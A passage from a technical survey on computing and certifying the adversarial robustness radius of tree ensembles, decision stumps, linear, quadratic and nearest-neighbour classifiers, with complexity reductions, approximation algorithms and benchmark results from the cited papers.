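The radius is the distance to the nearest "no" box, which is 2 in ℓ∞, 2.83 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ1. A tree's leaves can be listed directly, whereas a ReLU network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ linear pieces. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for ℓ∞ that runs in time proportional to the number of nodes. The algorithm updates the distance on the way down the tree, since each test changes only one side of the box. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to every ℓp norm and to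 ℓ0, which counts how many features change.

Finding a smallest set of features whose change flips the decision is one form of contrastive explanation. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), all the local versions of the contrastive explanation problem take polynomial time for decision trees but are intractable for decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules that look just as simple.

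### Why a sum of trees is hard

Each leaf in a tree ensemble holds a number, and the output f(x) is the sum of the numbers at the leaves x reaches, one per tree. The ensemble decides "yes" when f(x) > 0. Boosted trees and many random forests work this way. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether such an ensemble ever outputs a positive number.

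The proof is a reduction from 3SAT. Each variable of the formula becomes a feature, which counts as true if it is above 1/2. Each of the m clauses becomes a tree with three tests, one for each of its variables. Only one path makes the clause false. For "a or b or not c", it is the path where a and b are false and c is true. The leaf at the end of that path holds −m, and the other three leaves hold 1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the leaves it reaches sum to m. If it makes any clause false, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore outputs "yes" for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

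This proof does not depend on the distance to the starting input. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the decision is "no" everywhere and the radius is infinite, so no fast algorithm can tell finite radii from infinite ones if P ≠ NP. Adding one more tree extends the argument to finite radii. The tree has a single test on a new feature y and adds m² + 1 to the output if y is above R. The starting input has y = 0 and all other features at 1/2 − η, which makes every variable false. (If that assignment satisfies the formula, the satisfiability question is already answered.) If the formula is satisfiable, raising some features by just over η flips the decision, so the ℓ∞ radius is η. If it is unsatisfiable, only raising y above R can flip the decision, so the radius is R.

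An algorithm that approximated the radius within a factor below R/η would therefore solve 3SAT. As in the Positive Cut proof, η can be exponentially small, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius even within an exponential factor, in ℓ∞ or in the other ℓp norms. This theorem seems to be unpublished, although *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses a similar reduction by Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer to prove that simplifying an ensemble is NP-hard. For ReLU networks, the reduction from set cover proved hardness only up to a logarithmic factor, and the exponential factor from Positive Cut required either a tiny change in the output or a very steep network. Trees avoid this restriction because their output jumps at every threshold.

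The hardness result holds even when each path in a tree has only two tests. The proof uses Max-2SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least K of a list of two-literal clauses. Each clause gets a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and the ensemble's output is the sum of these trees minus K − 1/2. This output is positive for some input exactly when some assignment satisfies at least K clauses. An extra tree like the one above again makes the radius finite. Replacing the sum with a majority vote does not remove the hardness. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a majority vote gives every input the same class, even if each member of the ensemble has bounded size.

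### Boxes that overlap

Finding the radius may still be much easier for ensembles from ordinary training than for these. Kantchelian and colleagues compute the exact radius with a mixed-integer program that has a yes/no variable for every distinct test and another variable for every leaf. On handwritten digits, they found tree ensembles consistently easier to fool than the other models they compared, including linear classifiers and a neural network. The solver can take exponential time. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact verification took 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

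Chen and colleagues turn the ℓ∞ problem into a search for cliques. To test a ball of radius ε, they discard every leaf whose box doesn't meet the ball. The remaining leaves become the vertices of a graph, with an edge between two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf from each of the K trees.

A clique of size K corresponds to a combination of leaves that some input in the ball reaches, because boxes that overlap in pairs all share a point. This follows from the same fact about intervals, applied to each feature separately. If every two of several intervals overlap, the largest left end lies to the left of the smallest right end, so all the intervals share a point. The ℓ∞ ball is itself a box, so the shared point can be chosen inside the ball. The ball is safe if no clique of size K has leaf values whose sum flips the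 decision.

For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the search takes time of order at most $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. For 20 trees with 8 leaves each and two features, these bounds are about 10¹⁸ and 100,000. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if either the number of features or the number of trees is fixed. In the second case, the exponent grows with the number of trees, which can't be avoided in general. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), finding the smallest set of features that flips the decision is W[1]-hard in the number of trees. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm for it takes time f(K) times a fixed power of the ensemble's size.

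### Lower bounds for large ensembles

For an ensemble with hundreds of trees and features, a sound verifier can compute a bound by taking the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately and adding up the values. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this bound to train robust ensembles. Like interval arithmetic, it can combine worst cases that no single input produces.

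A one-feature example adapted from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) shows how. Three trees each have one test and output 1 or −1. The first outputs −1 if x ≤ 10, the second if x > 12 and the third if x > 17. At x = 11 all three output 1, so the sum is 3. Moving x down to 10 flips the first tree and moving it above 12 flips the second, but no value of x flips both. The decision changes only above 17, so the radius is 6. The separate bound treats the first two trees as if they could flip together, so it certifies a radius of only 1. Raising the third threshold can make the ratio of the true radius to the certified one arbitrarily large.

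Chen and colleagues reduce this error by merging trees. They divide the ensemble into groups of two to four trees and find all the cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a leaf of a new, larger tree, and the new leaf's box is the intersection of the boxes in the clique. Adding up the worst values of these merged trees gives a better bound. In the example, merging the first two trees shows that at most one of them can flip, and the certified radius becomes 6. Repeating the merging until one tree is left gives the exact answer, but usually takes exponential time. Every earlier stage also gives a sound bound.

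The table shows some of their ℓ∞ results for boosted trees with ordinary training, on features scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Exact radius | Clique method | Linear relaxation | Time, exact | Time, cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
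| Clothing images | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

Across all nine datasets, the approximation ratio was between 1 and about 1.5. The ratios for the slowest cases are rough, because the exact average covers only 50 inputs while the certified average covers 500. Fast-Lin's ratios of 2.5 and 3 came from toy networks with at most 40 hidden units, whereas these are full-sized models. The linear relaxation, which lets the yes/no variables of the exact program take fractional values, was almost as slow as the exact solver and certified a radius 3 to 8 times too small.

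The bounds stayed fairly tight after robust training, with a worst ratio of about 1.4. On digits, robust training raised the average exact radius from 0.011 to 0.264, and the clique method certified an average of 0.253. For a robustly trained digit ensemble of 200 trees, the clique method proved 78 per cent of test digits robust at radius 0.2, taking about 13 seconds per digit.

For other norms, the ball is not a box. Overlapping boxes can then each meet the ball even though their intersection lies outside it. Wang and colleagues therefore also compute the distance from the starting input to the intersection of each clique's boxes. On ensembles of 20 trees, their ℓ1 method gave the same error rate as exact verification on four datasets. On the fifth, it gave 8.8 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for exact verification.

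### Stumps and the Knapsack problem

A decision stump is a tree with a single test. Sums of stumps are simple enough that the norm alone decides whether the exact problem is hard. Take three stumps, each on its own feature:

$$f(x) = 5 - 6\,[x_1 > 5] - 4\,[x_2 > 3] - 3\,[x_3 > 3],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The starting input is the origin, with output 5.

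| Features moved past their thresholds | Output | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₃ | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x₂ and x₃ | −2 | 3 | 4.24 | 6 |

Adding more features to either of the last two rows never makes the change smaller. The radius is therefore 3 in ℓ∞, 4.24 in ℓ2 and 5 in ℓ1. The best attack moves x₁ in ℓ1, and moves x₂ and x₃ in the other two norms.

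In ℓ∞, moving one feature doesn't limit how far the others can move. Andriushchenko and Hein can therefore find the worst value within reach for each feature separately and add up the results. If several stumps test the same feature, they sort the thresholds and keep a running total. Certifying T stumps exactly takes O(T log T) time. The ℓ0 norm is also easy, because the best attack moves the features with the largest effects. In the example, moving x₁ alone is enough to change the prediction, so the ℓ0 radius is 1.

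For finite p above 0, changes to different features share one budget, and Wang and colleagues prove that exact verification is NP-complete. They reduce from Knapsack, the problem of choosing items with total weight at most C and total value at least D. Each item with weight w and value v becomes a stump on its own feature. The stump's threshold is $w^{1/p}$ away from the feature's original value, and passing it lowers the output by v. The p-th power of the size of a change is then the total weight of the chosen items, and the attack succeeds if the total drop reaches D. The published proof doesn't carefully handle inputs exactly on a threshold or outputs of exactly zero. If all weights and values are whole numbers, replacing C with C + 1/2 and D with D − 1/2 fixes both problems and leaves room to round the roots $w^{1/p}$ to finitely many digits.

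Wang and colleagues also adapt the standard dynamic program for Knapsack. It goes through the features one by one and records the lowest output possible with each budget. Since a budget can be any real number, they round budgets to a grid in the direction that keeps the bound sound. On ensembles of 20 stumps, the verified ℓ1 error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact error, and verification was 40 to 120 times faster than with the exact solver.

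### Approximation as close as one likes

Wang and colleagues don't state an approximation ratio for this method. A fixed grid can introduce an additive error of about one grid step of the budget per feature, which may be large compared with a small radius. The papers on trees discussed here don't settle whether a guaranteed ratio close to 1 is possible, but work on Knapsack does.

Suppose that each feature has one stump. Let $w_i$ be the distance to threshold i, $v_i$ the drop in the output beyond it, and D the output at the starting input. Stumps that would raise the output can be ignored. Then

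$$r_0^{\,p} = \min_S \sum_{i \in S} w_i^{\,p} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in S} v_i \ge D.$$

This is the Minimum Knapsack problem, with $w_i^p$ as the cost of item i. Bentz and Le Bodic (2016), in *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"*, approximate its optimum within a factor of 1 + ε in time O(n³/ε) for n items. They first compute an upper bound U that is at most twice the optimum. They then round every cost up to a multiple of εU/(2n) and solve the rounded problem exactly by dynamic programming, which is fast because the rounded costs are small multiples of that unit. Rounding adds at most εU/2 to the cost of any set, which is at most ε times the optimum.

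Dividing the resulting cost by 1 + ε gives a certified lower bound on $r_0^p$, and its p-th root is a certified radius with an approximation ratio of at most $(1+\varepsilon)^{1/p}$. The grid now adapts to the size of the radius. If several stumps share a feature, the attacker chooses at most one option from that feature's list of distances and drops. This version is called Minimum-Cost Multiple-Choice Knapsack, and Bringmann and Nakos (2026) observe in *Robustifying Sparse Matrix Multiplication* that it can be approximated efficiently. Rounding again works if one tries each option's cost c as the highest cost in the best attack, discards all higher-cost options, and rounds the remaining costs up to multiples of εc/n, where n is now the number of features. For the right c, rounding adds at most εc, which is at most ε times the optimum, so the lowest-cost result over all c is within a factor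 of 1 + ε of the optimum.

For finite p, the radius of a sum of stumps is NP-hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate as closely as one likes. If the trees have depth two instead, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius even to within an exponential factor, unless P = NP.

### Ensembles trained to be easy to verify

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hard cases by restricting training. An ensemble is large-spread for a radius k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Each feature can then cross thresholds in at most one tree within a ball of radius k. In the earlier example with thresholds 10, 12 and 17, 10 and 12 are too close together for k = 2, but 12 and 17 are far enough apart.

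In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees change different features, so they can be combined without interfering. For a majority vote of m trees, the verifier computes the distance at which each tree flips, sorts these distances, and combines the smallest (m + 1)/2 of them. In ℓ∞ the combined distance is their maximum, and in ℓp it is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. If the result is at most k, it is the exact radius; otherwise, the ball of radius k is safe. This takes O(N + m log m) time in any ℓp norm, where N is the total number of nodes.

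The problem is easy for a vote because every tree counts equally, so the attacker always prefers the trees that the smallest perturbations can flip. In a boosted ensemble, flipping such a tree may hardly change the sum. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, show that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles takes linear time in ℓ∞ but is NP-hard in ℓ0 and in ℓp for every whole number p. For ℓ1 they reduce from Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target G. Their extension to larger p, which raises the numbers to the p-th power, doesn't work as written. For example, with p = 2, the numbers 3 and 3, and the target 4, the attack succeeds although no subset adds up to 4. The result holds if the thresholds are placed at p-th roots, as in the Knapsack reduction. The approximation for stumps also works for these ensembles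 if the radius is below k, with each tree's leaves as the list of options.

Simply selecting suitable trees from an ordinary forest doesn't work well, because finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard and, in the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees violated the large-spread condition. For majority-vote ensembles, they therefore also shift thresholds apart after training. For boosted ensembles, they prevent each new tree from using thresholds too close to existing ones. The table compares these ensembles with ordinary ones at the largest ℓ∞ radius tested. Robustness is the share of test inputs classified correctly throughout the ball. A range means that the exact verifier, SILVA, ran out of time on some inputs.

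| Ensemble and data | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, digits | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.94 |
| Vote, clothing | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.89 |
| Vote, malware | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Vote, web spam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Boosted, digits | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.97 |
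| Boosted, clothing | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47–0.89 | 0.88 |
| Boosted, web spam | 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.96 |

The voting ensembles lose up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, most on malware and spam, where attacks are a practical concern. The boosted ensembles lose no accuracy in ℓ∞ and at most 3 points in ℓ0 and ℓ1, perhaps because each new tree is trained to correct the earlier trees' errors.

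Verification becomes much faster in most cases. Checking the voting ensemble on the whole digit test set took 129 seconds. SILVA took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest, with a limit of two minutes per input, and left 168 inputs undecided. For boosted ensembles on 500 clothing images at radius 0.015, verification took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for SILVA. For boosted ensembles on digits, however, SILVA was as fast or faster.

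These tests use small radii, and the restriction tightens quickly as the radius grows. Different trees' thresholds on the same feature must be more than 2k apart, so if the feature lies between 0 and 1, at most 34 trees can use it at k = 0.015. At k = 0.25, which is close to the average radius that Chen and colleagues measured for the robustly trained digit ensemble, at most two trees can use it.

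## The radius of linear, quadratic and nearest-neighbour classifiers

One formula gives the radius of a linear classifier in every norm. An algorithm can find the radius of a nearest-neighbour classifier exactly in polynomial time, even when the classifier stores 60,000 images. Computing the radius becomes hard when the linear function is replaced by a quadratic one, when many neighbours vote, or when the nearest-neighbour classifier compares distances in ℓ1 instead of ℓ2.

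### The dual-norm formula

Let f(x) = w · x + b, with the decision "yes" where f(x) > 0. A change δ alters the output by w · δ, which is at most $\|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$ in absolute value, where q denotes the dual norm. For every w some direction attains this limit, so the output reaches zero at a distance of exactly

$$r_0 = \frac{|w \cdot x_0 + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

This is the Lipschitz certificate again. It is exact here because the slope is the same everywhere. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 14 at the origin:

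| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Radius | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3.5 | (0, 3.5) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2.8 | (−1.68, 2.24) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 2 | (−2, 2) |

With several classes, class j has the score $w_j \cdot x + b_j$, and the highest score wins. If c is the predicted class, the radius is

$$r_0 = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{(w_c - w_j)\cdot x_0 + b_c - b_j}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}.$$

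The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the predicted class scores 10 and two others score 9 and 8. If their weight vectors differ from the predicted class's by ℓ2 norms of 1 and 5, respectively, their boundaries with it are at distances 1 and 0.4.

### Discrete inputs with prices

In spam or malware detection, some changes are worse for the attacker than others. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) therefore measures a change by a weighted ℓ1 cost, $\sum c_i |\delta_i|$, with a large weight $c_i$ on, for example, removing the link that a spam message exists to spread. For a linear classifier with real inputs, only the denominator of the formula changes. It becomes the largest $|w_i|/c_i$, because the attacker changes only the input with the greatest effect per unit of cost.

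If each input is a word that is either present or absent, the attacker has to choose a set of words to change. If every change adds the same amount to the distance from the original input, taking the words with the largest effects first is optimal. If the amounts differ, the problem is Minimum Knapsack, as for decision stumps, so it is NP-hard but easy to approximate.

Suppose a message has a score of 5 and contains three words that the attacker can remove. Removing each one lowers the score by 5, 3 and 2 respectively, at costs of 4, 2 and 1. The lowest-cost attack removes the second and third words, at a total cost of 3. The continuous formula gives 5/2 = 2.5, which is a valid lower bound on that cost.

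*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses lower bounds on the cost of reaching an adversarial example to guide an exact search. It builds a graph whose nodes are the possible inputs and whose edges are the permitted changes, then searches it with A*. A* always continues from the input with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the lower bound on the remaining cost. Because the bound never overestimates, the first adversarial example that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. If the cost is a norm, any certified continuous radius can serve as the bound, so the method isn't limited to linear models. However, the search can take exponential time.

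### Quadratic classifiers

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026), a survey of complexity results, lists the radius problem as solvable in polynomial time for a single linear classifier on inputs of 0 and 1, but NP-complete for an ensemble of linear classifiers. Computing the ℓ∞ radius also becomes hard when the degree of the classifier's polynomial rises from 1 to 2.

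Let $f(x) = \theta - x^{\top} A x$, where θ > 0 and A is a symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal. The expression $x^{\top} A x$ is linear in each coordinate separately, so its maximum over the ℓ∞ ball of radius r lies at a corner. That maximum is r²M, where M is the maximum over all vectors of signs, and the radius at the origin is therefore

$$r_0 = \sqrt{\theta / M}.$$

Computing M is known as Quadratic Programming, and it includes Max-Cut as a special case. Because of the square root, approximating the radius within a factor γ is the same as approximating M within γ².

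For a triangle, the function is f(x) = 4 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. Three signs can't all differ from one another, so M = 1 and the ℓ∞ radius is 2, reached at (2, 2, −2). The ℓ2 problem is easy because the largest eigenvalue of A replaces M. Here that eigenvalue is 1/2, so the radius is 2.83. The ℓ2 problem stays easy with linear terms, since an SDP maximises any quadratic function exactly over a single Euclidean ball.

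For ℓ∞, *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) forms a semidefinite program (SDP) by replacing each coordinate of the change with a vector $u_i$ of length at most δ and adding a unit vector $u_0$ to handle the linear terms. If the output cannot cross zero in the SDP, the ball of radius δ is safe. On the triangle, three vectors at 120° to one another raise M from 1 to 1.5, so the SDP certifies a radius of √(4/1.5), or about 1.63.

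The Grothendieck-type rounding used for Lipschitz constants turns vectors into signs and loses part of the objective. Awasthi and colleagues keep the objective and let the ball grow instead. They split each vector into $u_i = t_i u_0 + v_i$, with $v_i$ at right angles to $u_0$. A random Gaussian vector ζ then turns the vectors into numbers:

$$\hat z_i = t_i + v_i \cdot \zeta.$$

The average of $\hat z_i \hat z_j$ is $\langle u_i, u_j\rangle$, so the average objective equals the SDP's value, and a constant fraction of draws does at least as well as the average. Each $\hat z_i$ has a standard deviation of at most δ, so the largest of the n coordinates is typically at most a constant times δ√(log n).

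For any δ, the algorithm either certifies the ball of radius δ or, with high probability, finds an adversarial example within distance O(δ√(log n)). For n = 784 inputs, √(ln n) is about 2.6, so this distance is at most about 2.6δ times an unspecified constant.

This factor is the square root of O(log n), the best known factor for Quadratic Programming, so a better factor for the radius would also give a better one for Quadratic Programming. Arora and colleagues proved in 2005 that Quadratic Programming is hard to approximate within $(\log n)^c$ for some c > 0, unless every NP problem has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Under the same assumption, the radius is therefore hard to approximate within $(\log n)^{c/2}$.

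Awasthi and colleagues prove similar bounds for training. If some quadratic classifier is correct throughout a ball of radius δ around every data point, their algorithm learns one that is robust at radius δ/O(√(log n)) on all but a small fraction of the data. They also show that no efficient learner can reduce the factor lost in the radius below the square root of the hardness factor for Quadratic Programming, unless NP = RP, which would give every NP problem a fast randomised algorithm. This doesn't follow from the hardness of checking a given classifier, because a learner could output an easier one, such as a constant classifier, which is perfectly robust on a single data point. The proof therefore uses about n² labelled points, placed so that every quadratic classifier that fits them robustly is close to the one that is hard to check.

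At degree 4 no such guarantee is possible if P ≠ NP. For whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, consider

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i (x_i^2 - 1)^2 - \eta.$$

The first two terms add up to zero only if every $x_i$ is 1 or −1 and the signs split the numbers $a_i$ into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the NP-complete Partition problem. If no split exists, the two terms add up to at least $1/(1 + \sum a_i^2)$, so with η at half that value the decision never changes and the radius is infinite. If a split exists, the ℓ∞ radius at the origin is below 1. An algorithm with any finite approximation factor would therefore tell the two cases apart.

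### An SDP attack on networks with one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues extend their method to ReLU networks with an SDP. It gives the same upper bound on the output as the 2018 output SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, restricted to one hidden layer, but they add a new step that rounds the solution into an attack. For a unit that pushes the output towards the other decision, they write |p|, where p is the number entering the unit, as the maximum of yp over y between −1 and 1. The SDP replaces both y and the network's input with vectors.

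Rounding must keep every y between −1 and 1, but the input may leave its ball. The algorithm therefore multiplies the random part of each y by a small ε and divides the random part of each input by ε. The average products stay the same, but the extra noise in the input can increase |p| for the units that have the opposite effect on the output, so the proof for quadratic classifiers no longer works. Awasthi and colleagues leave open which structural property of a network would give a guarantee. The exponential hardness result from Positive Cut rules out a guarantee for all networks with one hidden layer, unless NP = RP.

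Awasthi and colleagues compared the SDP attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and moves back within the allowed range. They tested a digit network with 1,024 hidden units that had been trained against attacks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The SDP attack found adversarial examples for 297 of 300 images on which PGD succeeded and 244 of 800 on which it failed. An image may therefore have an adversarial example within the radius even when PGD finds none.

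Each SDP took about 200 seconds, so Awasthi and colleagues targeted only the class with the second-highest score. That class may not be the nearest, so the full method might find more adversarial examples. To keep the rounded images within 0.3, they solved the SDP for a radius of only 0.021.

### One nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Under Euclidean distance, an input x is at least as close to point c as to point a if

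$$2(c - a)\cdot x \;\ge\; \|c\|^2 - \|a\|^2,$$

because the term ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the region in which c is the nearest point, its Voronoi cell, is a polyhedron.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) compute the radius by solving one optimization problem for each training point c whose label differs from the input's. Each problem is to find the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to c as to every training point with the input's label. This is a convex quadratic program in ℓ2 and a linear program in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The radius is the smallest of the optimal values, and n training points require fewer than n programs.

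Suppose the input is the origin, the training points with its label are (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the only training point with the other label is (4, 1). An input is at least as close to (4, 1) as to the other two points when 8x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 8 and 8x₁ + 8x₂ ≥ 8. The nearest input to the origin that satisfies both inequalities is (1, 0), which is equally far from all three training points, so the radius is 1. Moving straight towards (4, 1) changes the label only after a distance of 1.18. An earlier paper claimed that the best attack always follows such a line, but Wang and colleagues show that searching only along these lines can overestimate the radius by an arbitrarily large factor.

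A lower bound needs no solver. To get closer to c than to a, the input has to cross the plane halfway between them, and its distance from that plane is

$$\frac{\|x_0 - c\|^2 - \|x_0 - a\|^2}{2\|c - a\|}.$$

In the example, the two distances are 0.89 and 0.71. The input must cross both planes, so the larger distance, 0.89, is a certified radius. With several points of the other label, the certified radius is the smallest of these bounds. The formula corresponds to a solution of the dual program with one nonzero variable. Other feasible dual solutions also give sound bounds, and the best ones give the exact radius.

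The lower bound also makes the exact method fast. For a handwritten digit there are about 54,000 quadratic programs, one for each training image with a different label. Wang and colleagues process the nearest images first and skip a program if its lower bound exceeds the smallest change found so far. On average they had to solve 2.5 programs. The exact ℓ2 radius averaged 1.491 over 100 digits, the lower bound 1.370 and the straight-line attack 1.851. On clothing images the averages were 1.128, 1.073 and 1.446. The lower bound's approximation ratio is thus about 1.09 on digits and 1.05 on clothing.

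Wang and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a convolutional network on images of digits, allowing ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The nearest-neighbour classifier had an error within that radius on exactly 27.1 per cent of images. For the network, an attack found errors on 81.7 per cent, and the verifier could not certify any images. On unaltered images, however, the network's error rate was lower, at 1.1 per cent against 3.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also warn that nearest-neighbour classifiers do badly on more complex images.

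### Other distances

These results require the classifier to use Euclidean distance. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, prove by a reduction from Knapsack that if the classifier uses ℓ1 distance, the radius is NP-hard to compute even with two training points. Let the points be $h$ and $g$, with $0 < h_i < g_i$ for every $i$, and start at the origin, which is nearer to $h$. Coordinate $i$ contributes $|x_i - h_i| - |x_i - g_i|$ to the difference between the distances to $h$ and $g$. This contribution is constant up to $h_i$, rises between $h_i$ and $g_i$, and then stays constant. Moving $x_i$ from 0 to $g_i$ adds $g_i$ to the ℓ1 distance moved and raises the contribution by $2(g_i - h_i)$, which correspond to the weight and value of a Knapsack item. As with stumps, the coordinates contribute separately, and rounding the weights approximates the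 ℓ1 radius of such a two-point classifier as closely as one likes.

The problem is also NP-complete when inputs are 0 or 1 and the distance counts the coordinates that differ. Practical cases can still be manageable. Barceló and colleagues used solvers that handled hundreds of features and thousands of training points in under two minutes. They found that at least 13 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white image of a 4 must change for it to be classified as a 9.

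Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates a related objective within any exponential factor for models with binary inputs, including k-nearest-neighbour models. Their objective is the squared error of the prediction plus a weighted penalty for the changes. The exponential factor can't apply to a finite radius that counts changed inputs, because with d inputs that radius lies between 1 and d.

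### More than one neighbour

When k is odd and there are two labels, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier outputs the majority label among the k training points closest to the input. To flip a "yes", (k + 1)/2 "no" points must be closer to the input than all but (k − 1)/2 of the "yes" points. For each choice of these "no" points and the excepted "yes" points, the permitted inputs again form a polyhedron, but the number of choices grows quickly with k. With 1,000 training points per label, there are 1,000 choices for k = 1, about 500 million for k = 3 and 83 trillion for k = 5. For Euclidean distance, the exact algorithm takes time $n^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial only if k is fixed.

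Barceló and colleagues show that k has to stay in the exponent unless FPT = W[1], and that the problem is NP-complete if k is part of the input. They reduce from the search for a clique of s vertices in a graph where all vertices have the same number of neighbours. Each vertex becomes a "yes" point at the same distance D from the origin. Two such points are also D apart if their vertices share an edge, and slightly farther apart otherwise. At or extremely close to the origin lie s "no" points, and 2s − 1 neighbours vote. To flip the decision, the input has to move from the origin until s "yes" points are at least as close as the "no" points. If those s points form a clique, they and the origin are the corners of a regular simplex, and its centre is at a distance of

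$$D\sqrt{\frac{s}{2(s+1)}}.$$

If the graph has no clique, the input has to move farther, but perhaps only very slightly. For triangles in a graph with 100 vertices, each with 10 neighbours, the proof guarantees a difference of only 0.08 per cent, so we can conclude little from it about how hard the radius is to approximate.

Wang and colleagues extend their fast lower bound to any k. For each "no" point, they find the distance to the (k + 1)/2-th farthest of its halfway planes. The bound is the (k + 1)/2-th smallest of these distances. The computation time doesn't depend on k, but the gap between the bound and the best attack grows with k. On images of 0 and 8, the average bound falls from 2.27 for k = 1 to 2.18 for k = 9, while the attack's average rises from 2.49 to 3.79, so the ratio between them rises from 1.1 to 1.7. The exact radius is unknown for k = 9, so it isn't clear which of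 them is loose.

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) gives an exact algorithm that searches outwards from the input's cell, where a cell is the set of inputs with the same k nearest neighbours. The search can still visit a huge number of cells, but stopping it early gives valid lower and upper bounds on the radius.

Attacks that examine fewer cells give only upper bounds. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, search only the cells that contain nearby training points with another label. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, replace the vote with a function that has a gradient. On images of the digits 3 and 5, their attack took 5 minutes and found changes 11 per cent larger than the exact radius for k = 1. For k =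 5 it found an average change of 3.09, compared with 3.25 for Yang and colleagues' method, which ran for 44 hours.

### Counting convex pieces

Yang and colleagues describe both nearest-neighbour classifiers and trees as divisions of the input space into polyhedra on which the decision is constant. Finding the point of one polyhedron nearest to a given input is a convex problem. An algorithm can therefore compute the radius in polynomial time if the inputs with a different decision form polynomially many polyhedra and the algorithm can list them.

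| Classifier | Convex pieces with another decision | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, C classes | at most C − 1 | formula |
| One tree with L leaves | fewer than L | linear time in ℓ∞ |
| One nearest neighbour, n points, Euclidean | fewer than n | polynomial time |
| k nearest neighbours, Euclidean | up to $n^{O(k)}$ | polynomial time for fixed k |
| Sum of T trees with L leaves each | up to $L^T$ | NP-hard |
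| ReLU network with n hidden units | up to $2^n$ | NP-hard |

The radius can be easy to compute even when the "no" region has many convex pieces. A sum of stumps can have exponentially many, yet its ℓ∞ radius can be computed with little more than a sort. The quadratic classifier $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ needs infinitely many. Its "no" region is everything on or outside the unit circle, and a convex piece of that region can touch the circle at only one point, since a chord between two points would pass through the inside. Yet for an input $x_0$ inside the circle, the ℓ2 radius is $1 - \|x_0\|_2$.

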